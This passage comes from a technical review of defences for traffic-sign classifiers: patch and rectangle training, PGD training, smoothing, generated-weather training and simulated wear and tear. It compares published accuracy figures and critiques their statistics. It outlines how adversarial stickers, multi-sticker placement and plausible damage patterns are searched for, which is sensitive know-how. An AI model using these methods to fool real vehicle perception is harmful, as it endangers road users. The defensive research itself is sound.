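| Rectangle training, full search | about 36 | 77% to 96% |

The last two counts are approximate because 84% and 90.5% of 40 are not whole numbers. These percentages are presumably averages over several training runs or attacks, like the smoothing figures, which come from five repeats. Repeating a test on the same 40 signs reduces the effect of chance in the training and the noise, but not in the choice of signs.

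Rectangle training clearly beat both PGD training and no defence. The benefit of PGD training over no defence is much less certain. The difference is 17.5 points, with a range from about −3 to 38 if the two results are treated as independent samples. Both networks were tested on the same signs, so comparing them sign by sign could give a clearer answer. If the PGD-trained network got seven extra signs right and lost none, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided less than 2% of the time. If it gained ten and lost three, that probability would be about 9%.

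The lead over randomised smoothing may also be exaggerated, because 90.5% was the best result from 16 versions of rectangle training. Wu and colleagues varied the rectangle's shape, the search method and the number of PGD steps, and accuracy ranged from 71% to 90.5%, with an average of 81.5%. They chose the best version by its score on the same 40 signs, which tends to exaggerate its accuracy. An average version would lead smoothing by about 19 points, with a margin of error nearly as large. The data are also too uncertain to tell whether the full search works better than the fast one. More PGD steps didn't reliably help. With the 10 × 5 rectangle and the full search, accuracy was 85% after training with 20 steps and 73.5% with 50.

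Li and Ji (2021) repeated the comparison in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, using the same 16 classes and 40 stop signs. Their figures were almost identical to the original ones: 24.3% for the ordinary network, 42.5% for the PGD-trained one, and 82.8% and 90.8% for the two kinds of rectangle training. This makes a programming error unlikely, but it adds little evidence about other signs.

Li and Ji also tried to improve the search. The worst place for a grey rectangle may not be the worst place for a coloured one, so they trained a second network to choose the position and colours together. They trained this generator and the classifier in turns, each against the current version of the other. The resulting classifier labelled 94.6% of the stickered stop signs correctly. That is only one or two more signs than the classifier trained with the full search, but clean accuracy rose from 92.9%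 to 98.5%, a more convincing gain if they measured it on the full validation set of 1,148 pictures. Training was long, at 5,000 epochs.

### Patches of different sizes

Wu and colleagues ran another test on nearly the whole validation set, where sampling error is only a few points. They used 15 pictures from 15 classes to design a square patch meant to make the network give any sign one chosen label. They then pasted the patch onto other pictures at random positions and angles.

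| Share of picture covered | No defence | PGD training | Randomised smoothing | Rectangle training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.38% | 96.77% | 95.39% | 94.69% |
| 5% | 75.87% | 86.93% | 83.28% | 90.68% |
| 10% | 58.62% | 70.21% | 68.17% | 88.41% |
| 15% | 40.68% | 66.11% | 53.86% | 81.79% |
| 20% | 33.10% | 51.13% | 48.79% | 72.30% |
| 25% | 22.47% | 40.77% | 33.10% | 58.71% |

PGD training clearly helps here, which makes it more plausible that the smaller gain on the stop signs was also real. Rectangle training helps more at every patch size, and it loses only about two points when patches double from 5%, the size used in training, to 10%. At 25%, a patch can hide most of a sign's symbol, so some of the errors may be unavoidable.

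With 10% patches, the rectangle-trained network makes fewer mistakes overall than the ordinary one if more than 11% of signs carry such a patch. Very few real signs do, so whether the defence is worthwhile again depends on how dangerous the attacked signs are.

These patches were also fairly weak, because one pattern had to work on every kind of sign and in any position. When Li and Ji computed a separate patch for each picture, patches covering 5% of the picture fooled the ordinary network 85% to 91% of the time, depending on the method. Even a 3 × 3 pixel patch, less than 1% of the picture, succeeded on more than a third of signs.

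A sticker meant for one stop sign doesn't need to work on other signs, so a real attacker can tailor it. A test that uses one pattern for all signs therefore overstates robustness. But the sticker has to work in many camera frames as the car approaches, and the attacker can't recompute it for each one, so a test that uses a new pattern for each picture probably understates robustness.

### Patches computed for each picture

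Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, tested this harder case on German signs. They used 8 × 8 patches, which cover 6.25% of the picture. After each change to the patch's colours, the attack tried moving the patch by two pixels and kept the move if it raised the loss. The full search tried all four directions, while a version that needed less computation tried one at random. Half the images in each training batch had no patch.

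In the final test, each picture was attacked from 33 starting points, with 100 or 1,000 steps from each. A picture counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack. The table gives accuracy on 1,273 test pictures.

| Patches in training | Clean | Patch fixed near a corner | Patch moves, full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 87.5% | 1.2% |
| Random colours and position | 98.0% | 93.3% | 20.1% |
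| Adversarial, fixed near a corner | 97.9% | 97.0% | 6.1% |
| Adversarial, random position | 97.9% | 96.6% | 83.6% |
| Adversarial, moves in random directions | 97.6% | 96.9% | 89.6% |
| Adversarial, moves with full search | 97.3% | 96.7% | 89.4% |

This is the best evidence for patch training on signs. The attack was much stronger than either of the two Wu and colleagues used, and the test set was 30 times larger than their set of 40 stop signs. Accuracy still rose from 1.2% to nearly 90%, with a margin of error under two percentage points.

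Training on signs partly covered with random colours barely helped, so ordinary augmentation with blank or noisy squares is no substitute for computing the attack. Training on patches in one corner left the network almost defenceless once the patch could move. This is a smaller version of the same mismatch between training and attack, since the training patches had the right size and kind of pattern but were in the wrong place.

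Searching for a position gave a result about six points higher than choosing one at random, but some of that gain came from extra computation. When Rao and colleagues gave every method the same number of forward passes, random directions still had the highest result, at 89.6%, but the full search fell to 76.8%, below the 80.0% for random positions. The full search uses most of its passes to test shifts, which leaves fewer for the colours.

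Patch training did not reduce clean accuracy here, in contrast to Wu and colleagues' results. Rao and colleagues suggest that patched pictures are so unlike clean ones that learning them doesn't interfere. They also kept patches out of the central 10 × 10 pixels so that the correct label would stay clear, and found that accuracy dropped significantly without this rule.

The rule also stops the attacker from putting the sticker on the digits, which is the most obvious option. Classifiers misread German signs most easily when the centre is covered. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* that blanking out a 9 × 9 square there raised an ordinary classifier's error rate to between 50% and 59%, compared with about 3% for squares at the border. An adversarial sticker in the same place would almost certainly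 do at least as much damage as a blank one. The figure of nearly 90% therefore applies to stickers that leave the symbol mostly visible.

### Several stickers and other shapes

Training on rectangles also covers many other shapes. An attacker who can choose every colour inside a rectangle can paint a heart and leave the other pixels unchanged, so the perturbation set already includes every shape that fits inside the rectangle. Wu and colleagues found that rectangle training helped against a heart, a large triangle, and a group of triangles with a circle. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) likewise found that robustness carried over well between patch shapes.

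The stickers on the 40 stop signs were too spread out to fit inside one small rectangle, so the 90.5% result shows that the training carried over to changes outside its perturbation set. But those stickers were in fixed positions, and an attacker could choose others. Long, thin stickers are another gap, such as the edge patches that *The Outline of Deception* (2025) uses against traffic signs.

Shua, David and Sharif (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, built a stronger attack from several stickers. It places four squares one at a time, each where a plain square raises the loss most, and then optimises all their colours. Together the squares cover about 5% of the picture. This attack was consistently the most damaging of those they compared on a rectangle-trained classifier, ahead of a single rectangle of the same total area. Stickers in the original fixed positions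 worked poorly on their signs.

| Network after rectangle training | Clean | Four stickers |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.81% | 67.53% |
| MobileNet | 92.50% | 45.28% |
| VGG | Training failed | Not tested |

These results are much worse than 90%, and they show that the choice of network matters. Part of the difference may come from the signs. Shua and colleagues used seven European warning and prohibition signs, all of them either red-bordered triangles or red-bordered circles. A classifier has to tell "no trucks" from "no overtaking" by the symbol alone, while a stop sign has a unique shape. The team made synthetic pictures by inserting symbols into 14 photographed scenes and adding blur, noise and darkness. The pictures were realistic enough that the rectangle-trained network, whose training included no real pictures, correctly labelled 93.38% of real GTSRB pictures of the same signs.

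Yang (2024), in *RED*, also found that splitting a patch helps the attacker. The defence classified small pieces of the sign and took a vote. With patches covering 10% of the picture, its accuracy on LISA signs was 75% when the patch was a single rectangle and 63% when it was split into several parts. On GTSRB, the figures were 91% and 83%.

The obvious response is to train on attacks that use several rectangles. The min-max problem allows this, but the search grows quickly with the number of stickers. With 256 positions for each, four stickers have more than 170 million possible arrangements, so the software would have to place them one at a time, as the attack does. Shua and colleagues trained only on single rectangles, and it is not yet known how much of the lost accuracy training on four would recover.

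### Do digital results set a minimum for real stickers?

All these experiments used digitally edited images. Wu and colleagues describe their results as "a lower bound on robustness to actual physical attacks", and Shua and colleagues make the same claim. They reason that a real sticker has to survive printing, changing light and many viewing angles, while a simulated one reaches the classifier exactly as designed. If a digital attacker can do everything a real one can and more, a classifier should do at least as well on the road as in the test.

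The argument is right that printing can only reduce the attacker's choice of colours, and the attacks on real signs described earlier did weaken when the view changed. But these two facts are not enough to establish its conclusion.

Accuracy measured against digital stickers isn't a guaranteed minimum for accuracy against real ones, because no gradient search is certain to find the worst sticker. The measurement can therefore overstate robustness even to digital stickers. In Rao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, one patch-trained network had an error rate of 18.1% after 100 attack steps and 57.2% after 1,000.

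The simulated stickers would also have to include every sticker a real attacker might use. An attacker can choose the number, size and position of the stickers, but the 40-sign test fixed all three. The four-sticker attack shows how much accuracy can fall when the attacker has some of that freedom, even with the stickers still limited to 5% of the picture.

Poor viewing conditions can hurt the classifier as well as the attack. A distant sign at dusk is harder to recognise even without a sticker, and adding one may be enough to cause a misclassification. Blur and off-centre crops make targeted attacks less reliable, but anything that makes the sign harder to read helps an untargeted attacker.

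There is little direct evidence either way. Yang tested two sets of specially redesigned signs under seven patch and sticker attacks each, comparing simulated signs with printed ones. Accuracy was lower on the printed signs in four of the 14 comparisons, by one or two percentage points. Each set had four signs with about 50 photographs of each, so the difference was only two to four photographs and could easily be due to chance. Both versions of the redesigned signs were also so robust that there was little room for a difference. A proper test would compare classifiers with and without the defence on photographs of ordinary signs with printed stickers designed to beat that defence.

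### Stickers and pixel noise together

Rectangle training gives little protection against noise. Under 20-step PGD at ε = 8, Wu and colleagues' rectangle-trained sign classifiers scored between 39% and 47%, compared with 24.65% for the ordinary network and 86.76% for the best PGD-trained one. At ε = 16, none of the rectangle-trained classifiers reached 8%.

Shua and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no defence against both noise and patches, and they trained separate classifiers for the two. Their noise-trained ResNet-18 scored 49.25% under AutoAttack at ε = 8, far below the roughly 87% that older studies measured with PGD on real signs. AutoAttack is stronger than PGD, but the gap is probably due more to the signs, since the seven in the 2024 study differ mainly in their symbols.

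In principle, a single network could train on the union of the two sets. The software would run both attacks on each picture and train on whichever produced the higher loss. With a 7-step noise attack and the fast rectangle search, an update would take about 30 times as much computation as an ordinary one. *RAMP* (2024) follows this approach for three kinds of noise, bounded in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, but does not include patches. The union would also leave out attacks that combine a sticker with noise, because the resulting picture belongs to neither set.

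A carmaker that can train against only one of the two attacks should choose stickers, which are far easier to use on a real sign. Training on patches that can be split into several pieces and placed anywhere, including over the symbol, would match a real sticker attack more closely than the training used for any published sign classifier described here.

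## Does it help against snow, rain and darkness?

Training on pixel noise gives a sign classifier little protection from bad weather and can make it slightly worse. In a 2026 test with severe simulated rain, a small classifier read 57.9% of signs correctly after ordinary training and 54.0% after PGD training. Training on realistic rain from a generative network worked better, with 59% to 70% read correctly, but this requires example pictures of the weather engineers expect.

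### How researchers measure robustness to weather

Tests of weather measure average accuracy instead of the worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as

E_(c∼C) [ P_(x,y)∼D ( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

where c is a corruption such as snow, C says how often each corruption occurs, and f(c(x)) is the classifier's answer to the corrupted picture. The formula gives the probability of a correct answer, averaged over the conditions. Nobody knows the true frequencies, so benchmarks usually weight all corruptions equally.

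Hendrycks and Dietterich built a benchmark by applying 15 corruptions, covering noise, blur, weather and digital faults, to ImageNet pictures at five levels of severity. They made a version for CIFAR-10 as well. They discourage researchers from training on the same corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to test networks on conditions that were not in their training data. They also cite earlier work in which training on one kind of blur did not prepare networks for other kinds.

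### Fine grain and broad shifts

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, compared an ordinary network with a PGD-trained one on the CIFAR-10 version. The table gives some of their results, averaged over the five severities.

| Corruption | Ordinary | PGD-trained | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.26% | 87.25% | −9.01 |
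| Glass blur | 56.77% | 80.17% | +23.40 |
| Shot noise (grain from low light) | 67.73% | 82.75% | +15.02 |
| Pixelation | 73.17% | 85.31% | +12.14 |
| Snow | 85.05% | 82.58% | −2.47 |
| Contrast | 82.25% | 77.00% | −5.25 |
| Brightness | 94.93% | 87.05% | −7.88 |
| Fog | 89.97% | 72.63% | −17.34 |

Yin and colleagues explain this pattern in terms of frequency. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad, slow changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). If two neighbouring pixels have values of 100 and 140, their average, 120, belongs to the coarse picture, and their difference, 40, belongs to the fine detail. Noise that adds 8 to one pixel and subtracts 8 from the other changes only the difference, while brighter light that adds 30 to both changes only the average.

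To test the idea, the team added one wave pattern at a time to the pictures, always with the same ℓ2 length. The ordinary network made many errors with all but the lowest frequencies. The PGD-trained network made far fewer errors with high frequencies but more with the very lowest. With random noise made up of only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of the PGD-trained one. PGD training apparently makes a network ignore fine detail and rely on broad shapes and shading. This helps with grain and many kinds of blur, but fog changes the shading. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) credits Tsuzuku and Sato with similar findings in 2019.

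However, frequency doesn't explain everything. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. In the most severe fog, its accuracy was 46.26%, compared with 74.29% for the ordinary network. They suggest that a network can't easily learn to ignore low frequencies because natural pictures hold most of their information there. Another possible reason is that fog reduces contrast, which added noise doesn't do.

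Some of the losses in the table also arise simply because the PGD-trained network starts 9 points lower on clean pictures. Snow lowers its accuracy by only another 4.67 points, compared with 11.21 for the ordinary network. Fog, however, lowers it by 14.62 points, compared with 6.29 for the ordinary network. On German signs, PGD training reduced clean accuracy by only about one point, so it might give a net gain in snow.

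Whether PGD training appears to help can also depend on the summary score. It raised average accuracy across all 15 corruptions from 77.28% to 80.95%, but it worsened the benchmark's usual score, mean corruption error, from 100 to 108. This score divides a network's error rate on each corruption by that of a reference network, here the ordinary one, so new errors raise it most where the reference network made few. On the brightness test, for example, PGD training raised the error rate from 5.07% to 12.95%, or 2.6 times the reference rate.

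### A contrary result from driving

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, trained systems that turn camera images directly into a planned path, adding adversarial noise to the images and to the signals that pass between parts of the system. The training reduced the average distance between the planned path and the correct one by 0.15 metres in tests with contrast changes, frost, snow, spatter and two kinds of noise.

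The gain is surprising because the same training made planning worse in clear conditions. For one of the two systems, the average error on unaltered images rose from 1.08 to 1.28 metres. The frequency account predicts a benefit for the two kinds of noise, but the average also includes the other four corruptions.

The result is only weak evidence about sign recognition, though. A planned path depends mostly on the road and on other vehicles, which are large, and a system can plan a good path for the next three seconds without reading a distant speed limit. Much of the training noise also went into internal signals that a separate sign classifier doesn't have.

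### Pixel-noise training on snowy and rainy signs

The most direct test is in *From Snow to Rain*, by Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026). They trained a small network, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, on 19,610 clear pictures from CURE-TSR. They tested it on snow and rain at five severities, with 3,334 pictures at each, and averaged the results over five training runs. For PGD training, they used ε = 8 and ten steps, and added the loss on the attacked picture to the loss on the clear one.

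In the most severe rain, the ordinary network scored 57.9% and the PGD-trained one 54.0%. In the most severe snow, both fell below 70%. PGD training did not produce the hoped-for gain in snow.

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) had found much the same on CURE-TSR in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, where they also trained on clear pictures and tested on corrupted ones.

| Condition | Ordinary | PGD-trained |
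|---|---|---|
| Snow | 52.0% | 53.0% |
| Rain | 62.6% | 62.3% |
| Haze | 57.2% | 50.9% |
| Darkness | 47.6% | 43.6% |

The losses in haze and darkness fit the frequency account, since haze and darkness mainly change an image's coarse structure. But too large an ε may have harmed these networks. In his thesis, Robey gives the PGD baseline's ε as 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale, or about 77 out of 255. Wu and colleagues' training on American signs had already failed at 32. The 2026 test used a reasonable ε and still showed no benefit in rain.

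One result contradicts the frequency account. When Robey and colleagues added labelled pictures of mild haze to the training data, the PGD-trained network classified 83.8% of signs correctly in somewhat thicker haze, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary network. In snow, the same two training methods differed by less than four percentage points at every severity tested. PGD training may help a network make better use of a few hazy examples, but Robey and colleagues don't discuss the result, and the experiment needs repeating.

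### AugMix and other mixtures of simple changes

Engineers can also train a model on pictures altered in many simple ways. AugMix does this by applying several chains of transformations to a picture and blending the results. It did very badly in the 2026 test, scoring 29.7% in the most severe rain and about 55% in the most severe snow.

Those figures probably underrate AugMix. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues left out part of the original method, a loss term that rewards the network for producing similar outputs for different versions of the same picture. In an earlier study by three members of the team, AugMix matched or beat its rivals on accuracy when only brightness or contrast changed. Robey and colleagues also report very low scores for AugMix on ImageNet pictures, but some of these look like the result of a fault in the experiment, because on three of the five corruptions it scored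 about 1% or less with 50 classes, where guessing would give 2%.

A related method, AutoAugment, did well on CIFAR-10. It uses a mixture of transformations that a search program selected for clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast changes from the mixture because the benchmark tests those. A network trained with the remaining transformations still scored 94.63% in fog and 89.39% in snow, both better than the ordinary network, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher too. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues did not include AutoAugment in their comparison, so it is unclear whether the benefit carries over to signs.

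### Wrong and confident

A classifier that misreads a snowy sign does less harm if it also reports low confidence, because the software can then discard the reading. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues therefore measured expected calibration error, the typical gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. The calculation sorts the test pictures by confidence, divides them into groups and compares the two numbers in each group:

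ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · | acc(b) − conf(b) |

Here n_b is the number of pictures in group b, n is the total number of pictures, acc(b) is the share of the group that the network labels correctly, and conf(b) is its average confidence. Suppose a network labels 100 signs in two groups of 50. In the first group its average confidence is 0.95 but it labels only 75% correctly, and in the second its average confidence is 0.60 and it labels 50% correctly. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15, or 15%.

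In the most severe snow and rain, the calibration error of the ordinary and PGD-trained networks exceeded 30%. For the AugMix network in rain, it was 54.6%, and accuracy was 29.7%. If that network was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was 29.7 + 54.6 = 84.3%. A confidence threshold would let many of its errors through.

### Training on generated weather

Robey and colleagues kept the min-max problem but replaced x + δ with the output of a generative network G, which takes a clear picture x and a short code z and returns the same scene in different conditions:

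min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_(z∈Z) L(θ, G(x, z), y) ]

With a generator for snow, changing the code z changes the amount and pattern of the snow, while the sign and its label should stay the same. Z is the set of allowed codes. For 64 × 64-pixel GTSRB pictures, Robey and colleagues used codes of eight numbers, each between −1 and 1. The attacker therefore searches over eight numbers instead of 12,288 pixel values, but can still change most of the picture greatly.

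No formula turns a sunny street into a snowy one, so the generator has to learn from examples. The researchers used an existing design called MUNIT, which works roughly as follows:

1. Collect one set of clear pictures and one set of snowy pictures. They don't have to show the same signs, and they need no labels.
2. Train an encoder to split each picture into a description of its content and a short code for its conditions.
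3. Train a decoder to rebuild a picture from a content description and a code.
4. Combine the content of a clear picture with a random code to produce a new snowy picture.
5. Train another network to distinguish these pictures from the original snowy ones, and adjust the generator until it can no longer do so reliably.

After that, the generator stays fixed while the sign classifier trains. Robey and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the code:

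- **Random draws.** The software picks codes at random and trains on the resulting pictures. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used one draw per picture.
- **The worst of k draws.** The software tries k random codes and trains on the one with the highest loss.
- **PGD in z.** The software runs T steps of PGD on the code instead of the pixels.

All three methods also include the loss on the clear picture. Drawing conditions at random trains the classifier for average rather than worst-case performance over the generated conditions. Average performance is closer to Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness. The other two methods give more weight to conditions in which the current classifier does badly.

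### Which search works best?

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues compared the three methods with k = 10 and T = 10. They trained each one once with generated weather at severity 2 and once at severity 5. The table shows the main results for the most severe rain.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.9% | Above 30% |
| PGD on pixels | 54.0% | Above 30% |
| AugMix | 29.7% | 54.6% |
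| One random draw, severity 5 | 59.2% | 20–22% |
| Worst of ten draws, severity 5 | 59.5% | 20–22% |
| PGD in z, severity 5 | 62.8% | 20.6% |
| One random draw, severity 2 | 66.1% | Not stated |
| PGD in z, severity 2 | 70.2% | Not stated |

The severity of the generated rain affected accuracy more than the search method did. Moving from severity 5 to severity 2 raised accuracy by about 7 points with either random draws or PGD in z, while replacing random draws with PGD in z raised it by about 4 points. At severity 5, training with random draws was barely better than ordinary training, although it improved calibration considerably.

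Oddly, training on milder rain prepared a network better for heavy rain. This may be because the generator doesn't reliably preserve the sign when it adds very heavy rain. The classifier would then train on pictures that no longer match their labels, as it does when a rectangle covers the digits on a speed limit sign. Snow had the opposite result for two of the methods, which scored 2 to 3 points higher in the heaviest snow after training at severity 5 than at severity 2.

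All three methods scored about 76% in the heaviest snow after severity 5 training, with a calibration error of around 20%. Mild snow left much less room for improvement. At severity 2, the PGD-trained network already classified 96.6% of signs correctly, and the best figure reported for generated snow was 97.2%, from a hybrid that starts PGD in z from the worst of ten random draws. The hybrid takes more computation to train than plain PGD in z and scored lower in the most severe rain, at 60.1%.

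The worst of ten draws worked almost no better than a single draw, perhaps because the software selects whole batches rather than individual pictures. In Robey and colleagues' algorithm, each trial draws a new code for every picture in a batch, and the software keeps the trial with the highest total loss. In a batch of 64, hard codes for some pictures largely cancel out easy codes for others. If losses roughly follow a bell curve, choosing the worst of ten codes separately for each picture would raise the typical loss by about 1.5 standard deviations, while choosing the worst of ten whole batches raises it by an eighth as much, or about 0.2. If Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used the same algorithm, their "worst" pictures were close to random ones.

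They also tested whether random draws and PGD in z differ in the most severe weather, comparing accuracy and calibration error in both snow and rain. Only the difference in rain accuracy, 66.1% versus 70.2%, was statistically significant (p = 0.016), and it would narrowly miss the usual threshold after correction for four comparisons. For accuracy in snow, the 95% interval runs from −1.3 to 1.9 points, so any difference is small. For calibration error in rain, the interval runs from −2.2 to 5.4 points, so there could be a substantial difference that five training runs were too few to detect.

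Random draws take much less compute than PGD in z, which needs ten gradient computations through both the generator and the classifier for every update. But even one random draw took longer than ten-step PGD on the pixels, presumably because the generator is much larger than this small classifier. Engineers could shorten training by generating many pictures in advance, which works for random draws because they don't depend on the classifier's current weaknesses.

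### From dark pictures to bright ones

Robey and colleagues also tested changes in brightness on GTSRB. They separated dark pictures from bright ones in the ten largest classes, then trained classifiers on labelled dark pictures and tested them on bright ones. The generator learned from examples of both how to brighten a picture. They describe this as a shift from night to day, but GTSRB comes from daytime video, so the dark pictures are more likely to show signs in shade or against a bright sky. The differences in light are still real rather than produced by visual-effects software, so the test is a useful complement to CURE-TSR.

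Robey's thesis reports accuracy of around 50% for the ordinary and PGD-trained networks and gains of 10 to 20 percentage points from generated brightness, but the published tables give different figures.

| Source | Ordinary | PGD on pixels | Generated brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues, 2020 | 40.3% | 34.7% | 48.3–64.8% |
| Robey's thesis, 2024 | 65.0% | 67.6% | 74.8–82.0% |

Both sets of results show a clear benefit from generated brightness, which makes that conclusion fairly safe. They differ on which search method is best. PGD in z scored highest in the 2020 results, by more than 14 points, but lowest of the generator-based methods in the thesis. Robey also found that PGD in z did about 20 points worse than random draws on low-contrast and high-contrast photographs of house numbers. He suggests that a gradient search explores only codes near its starting point, while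 random draws cover the whole range.

Carmakers usually have the opposite problem, with plenty of daytime pictures and few dark ones. Robey and colleagues also tested this case, using a brightness generator trained on GTSRB to prepare a classifier for dark CURE-TSR pictures. Accuracy rose from 47.6% with ordinary training to between 67.8% and 73.0%. This is encouraging because the generator was trained on a different country's signs.

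For darkness, an engineer should first try the simpler remedy of rescaling brightness, as Temel and colleagues' classifiers did, and then test how much a generator improves on it.

### The generator needs examples of the expected weather

A generator can only reproduce the kinds of weather in its training pictures. Robey and colleagues' results with snow suggest how much this matters. They trained classifiers with two generators, one that had learned from CURE-TSR's own snow and one from the simulated snow in the ImageNet benchmark, and then tested the classifiers on snowy CURE-TSR signs.

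| Source of the generator's snow | Accuracy on snowy CURE-TSR signs |
|---|---|
| No generator, ordinary training | 52.0% |
| ImageNet benchmark | 59.4–62.2% |
| CURE-TSR | 72.3–74.5% |

Accuracy rose by 20 to 23 points when the snow in training matched the snow in the test, but by only 7 to 10 points when it didn't. Both kinds of snow were simulated, and a person would recognise either as snow. Some of the difference may come from the pictures, since ImageNet shows mostly animals and objects, but training also had to match the test closely in the sticker tests.

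The generator doesn't need examples of the worst weather. In one experiment, Robey and colleagues gave it only clear and severity 2 pictures, then tested the classifier at severity 5. They compared this classifier with ones produced by ordinary and PGD training on the same pictures. Those two methods used labels for all the pictures, while the generator needed none for the severity 2 pictures.

| Condition at severity 5 | Ordinary | PGD on pixels | Worst of ten generated pictures |
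|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
| Loss of colour | 78.8% | 64.9% | 89.4% |

This is the fairest comparison of the two approaches, because every classifier had some access to mild examples of the test condition. Training with the generator scored 8 to 23 points higher than adding those examples directly to the training set. The generator probably helps because it can show each clear sign under many different patterns of snow. The rain result agrees with the 2026 finding that training at severity 2 can work well at severity 5.

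Martínez-Martínez and colleagues had no such baseline. Their ordinary, PGD and AugMix networks were trained without images of snow or rain, while the other methods used a generator trained on such images. Part of those methods' reported advantage therefore comes from knowing the test condition in advance, which Hendrycks and Dietterich's rule is meant to prevent. This is less of a problem for a carmaker, who already knows that cars will be driven in snow, but the comparison can't show how a classifier would perform in a condition nobody anticipated.

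The quality of the generator also matters. Robey and colleagues saved eight versions of one generator at different points in its training and used each to train a classifier of house numbers. The earliest version produced little more than random noise and gave no benefit. Robustness improved as the pictures became more realistic. The researchers acknowledge that even a good generator is not guaranteed to produce pictures that reflect real conditions.

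Conditions can also occur together, such as snow at dusk. Robey and colleagues handled this by feeding the output of one generator into another. On house numbers that differed from the training pictures in both brightness and contrast, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.2%, although neither generator had learned from pictures with both changes. On ImageNet pictures with fog and low contrast, accuracy rose from 8.4% but reached only 23.2%. They did not test combined conditions on signs.

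A generator trained on CURE-TSR's simulated snow learns to imitate the visual-effects program that produced it, and the test pictures come from the same program. Real snow may differ from this simulated snow at least as much as the ImageNet benchmark's snow does, and that difference alone removed more than half of the gain. Snow can also stick to a sign and hide part of the symbol, which no classifier can undo.

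Training on many different corruptions may be more useful than accurately modelling one when engineers cannot anticipate the conditions. Yin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on all the corruptions they could generate except one, then tested them on that one. Accuracy rose from 82.25% to 90.15% for contrast and from 56.77% to 85.03% for glass blur. For fog it barely changed, at 90.61% compared with 89.97%, but the PGD-trained network reached only 72.63%.

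## Does it help against damage, shadows and stray light chosen to mislead?

Training on simulated damage, shadows or light makes a sign classifier harder to fool, but an attacker who can search for the worst version still often succeeds. In one study, a classifier retrained on simulated wear and tear still misread about half the signs in one collection and nearly two thirds in another. A likely reason is that the researchers trained on random damage, because finding the worst damage for every training picture takes much longer. Several studies of shadows and light also trained on random examples instead of searching for the worst ones.

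### Ordinary damage and the worst plausible damage

Rust, shadows, glare and stuck leaves attract little attention on a road sign. *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2024) proposes using a leaf as an attack because it looks like an accident. Hsiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous*, point out that sunlight reflected from a building can mislead a classifier even without an attacker. An attacker can compare many such changes and use the one that the classifier handles worst.

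Average accuracy therefore suits ordinary damage, as it does weather, while deliberate damage calls for worst-case accuracy. If G(x, z) is a picture of sign x with damage z, and f is the classifier's answer, then

worst-case accuracy = P_((x,y)∼D) [ f(G(x, z)) = y for every z ∈ Z ]

Here Z is the set of all damage patterns that would pass as natural. Suppose 1% of the patterns in Z make the classifier misread a certain stop sign, and all patterns are equally common. Ordinary damage then causes an error 1% of the time. But someone who tries 400 random patterns on a copy of the classifier has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰) of finding one that causes an error.

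A carmaker can use average accuracy to estimate how often its cars will misread worn signs in normal driving, but it needs worst-case accuracy to judge whether someone could disable a particular sign without making a road inspector suspicious. Worst-case accuracy also has some relevance to accidental damage, because a sign that happens to rust in a harmful pattern may mislead every passing car that uses the same classifier until somebody repairs the sign.

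### Simulated wear and tear

Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, simulated cracks, rust, peeling paint and dirt. They trained an image-translation network on 2,272 pictures of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones. The network works much like the snow generators, with a short code that controls the type and amount of damage, but it learned from real damage instead of visual effects. The attack starts with a random code and tries many variations, keeping those that most reduce the classifier's confidence in the correct answer. It is a black-box attack because it needs only the classifier's scores.

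The team tested the attack on 604 pictures from a mixed collection of signs (14 classes) and 309 high-quality pictures selected from GTSRB (10 classes). Its average success rate across eight classifiers was 91.41% on the mixed collection and 93.32% on the GTSRB pictures.

Those figures count as worst-case errors only if the damage is plausible. Irshad and colleagues asked 32 people to rate pictures for realism from 1 to 5. Real signs averaged 4.17, the simulated damage 3.66, and simulated shadows from an earlier attack only 1.66. The damage looked fairly natural, though the test used ten pictures for each method. A realism rating also doesn't show whether a person could still tell a 30 sign from an 80. When the search moved further from its starting point, the attack succeeded more often but the picture looked less like the original sign, so some of the successes may involve signs that people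 would also struggle to read.

The simulated damage also resembled the real damage on the team's own signs more than the real damage in an outside collection. On a statistical measure of the distance between two sets of pictures, where lower means more alike, it scored 25.46 against the team's signs and 71.64 against the outside collection. Differences in the signs and cameras may explain part of this gap.

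### Retraining on the damage

To test a defence, Irshad and colleagues retrained ResNet-18 with simulated damage of random severity on half the training pictures. They call this adversarial training, but it is data augmentation rather than min-max training because, as they state, it does not search for the worst damage to each picture.

The test was harsher than the training because the attack searched for damage that fooled the retrained network. The table gives the accuracy of each defence, including two purification methods that leave the classifier unchanged and try to clean the picture first.

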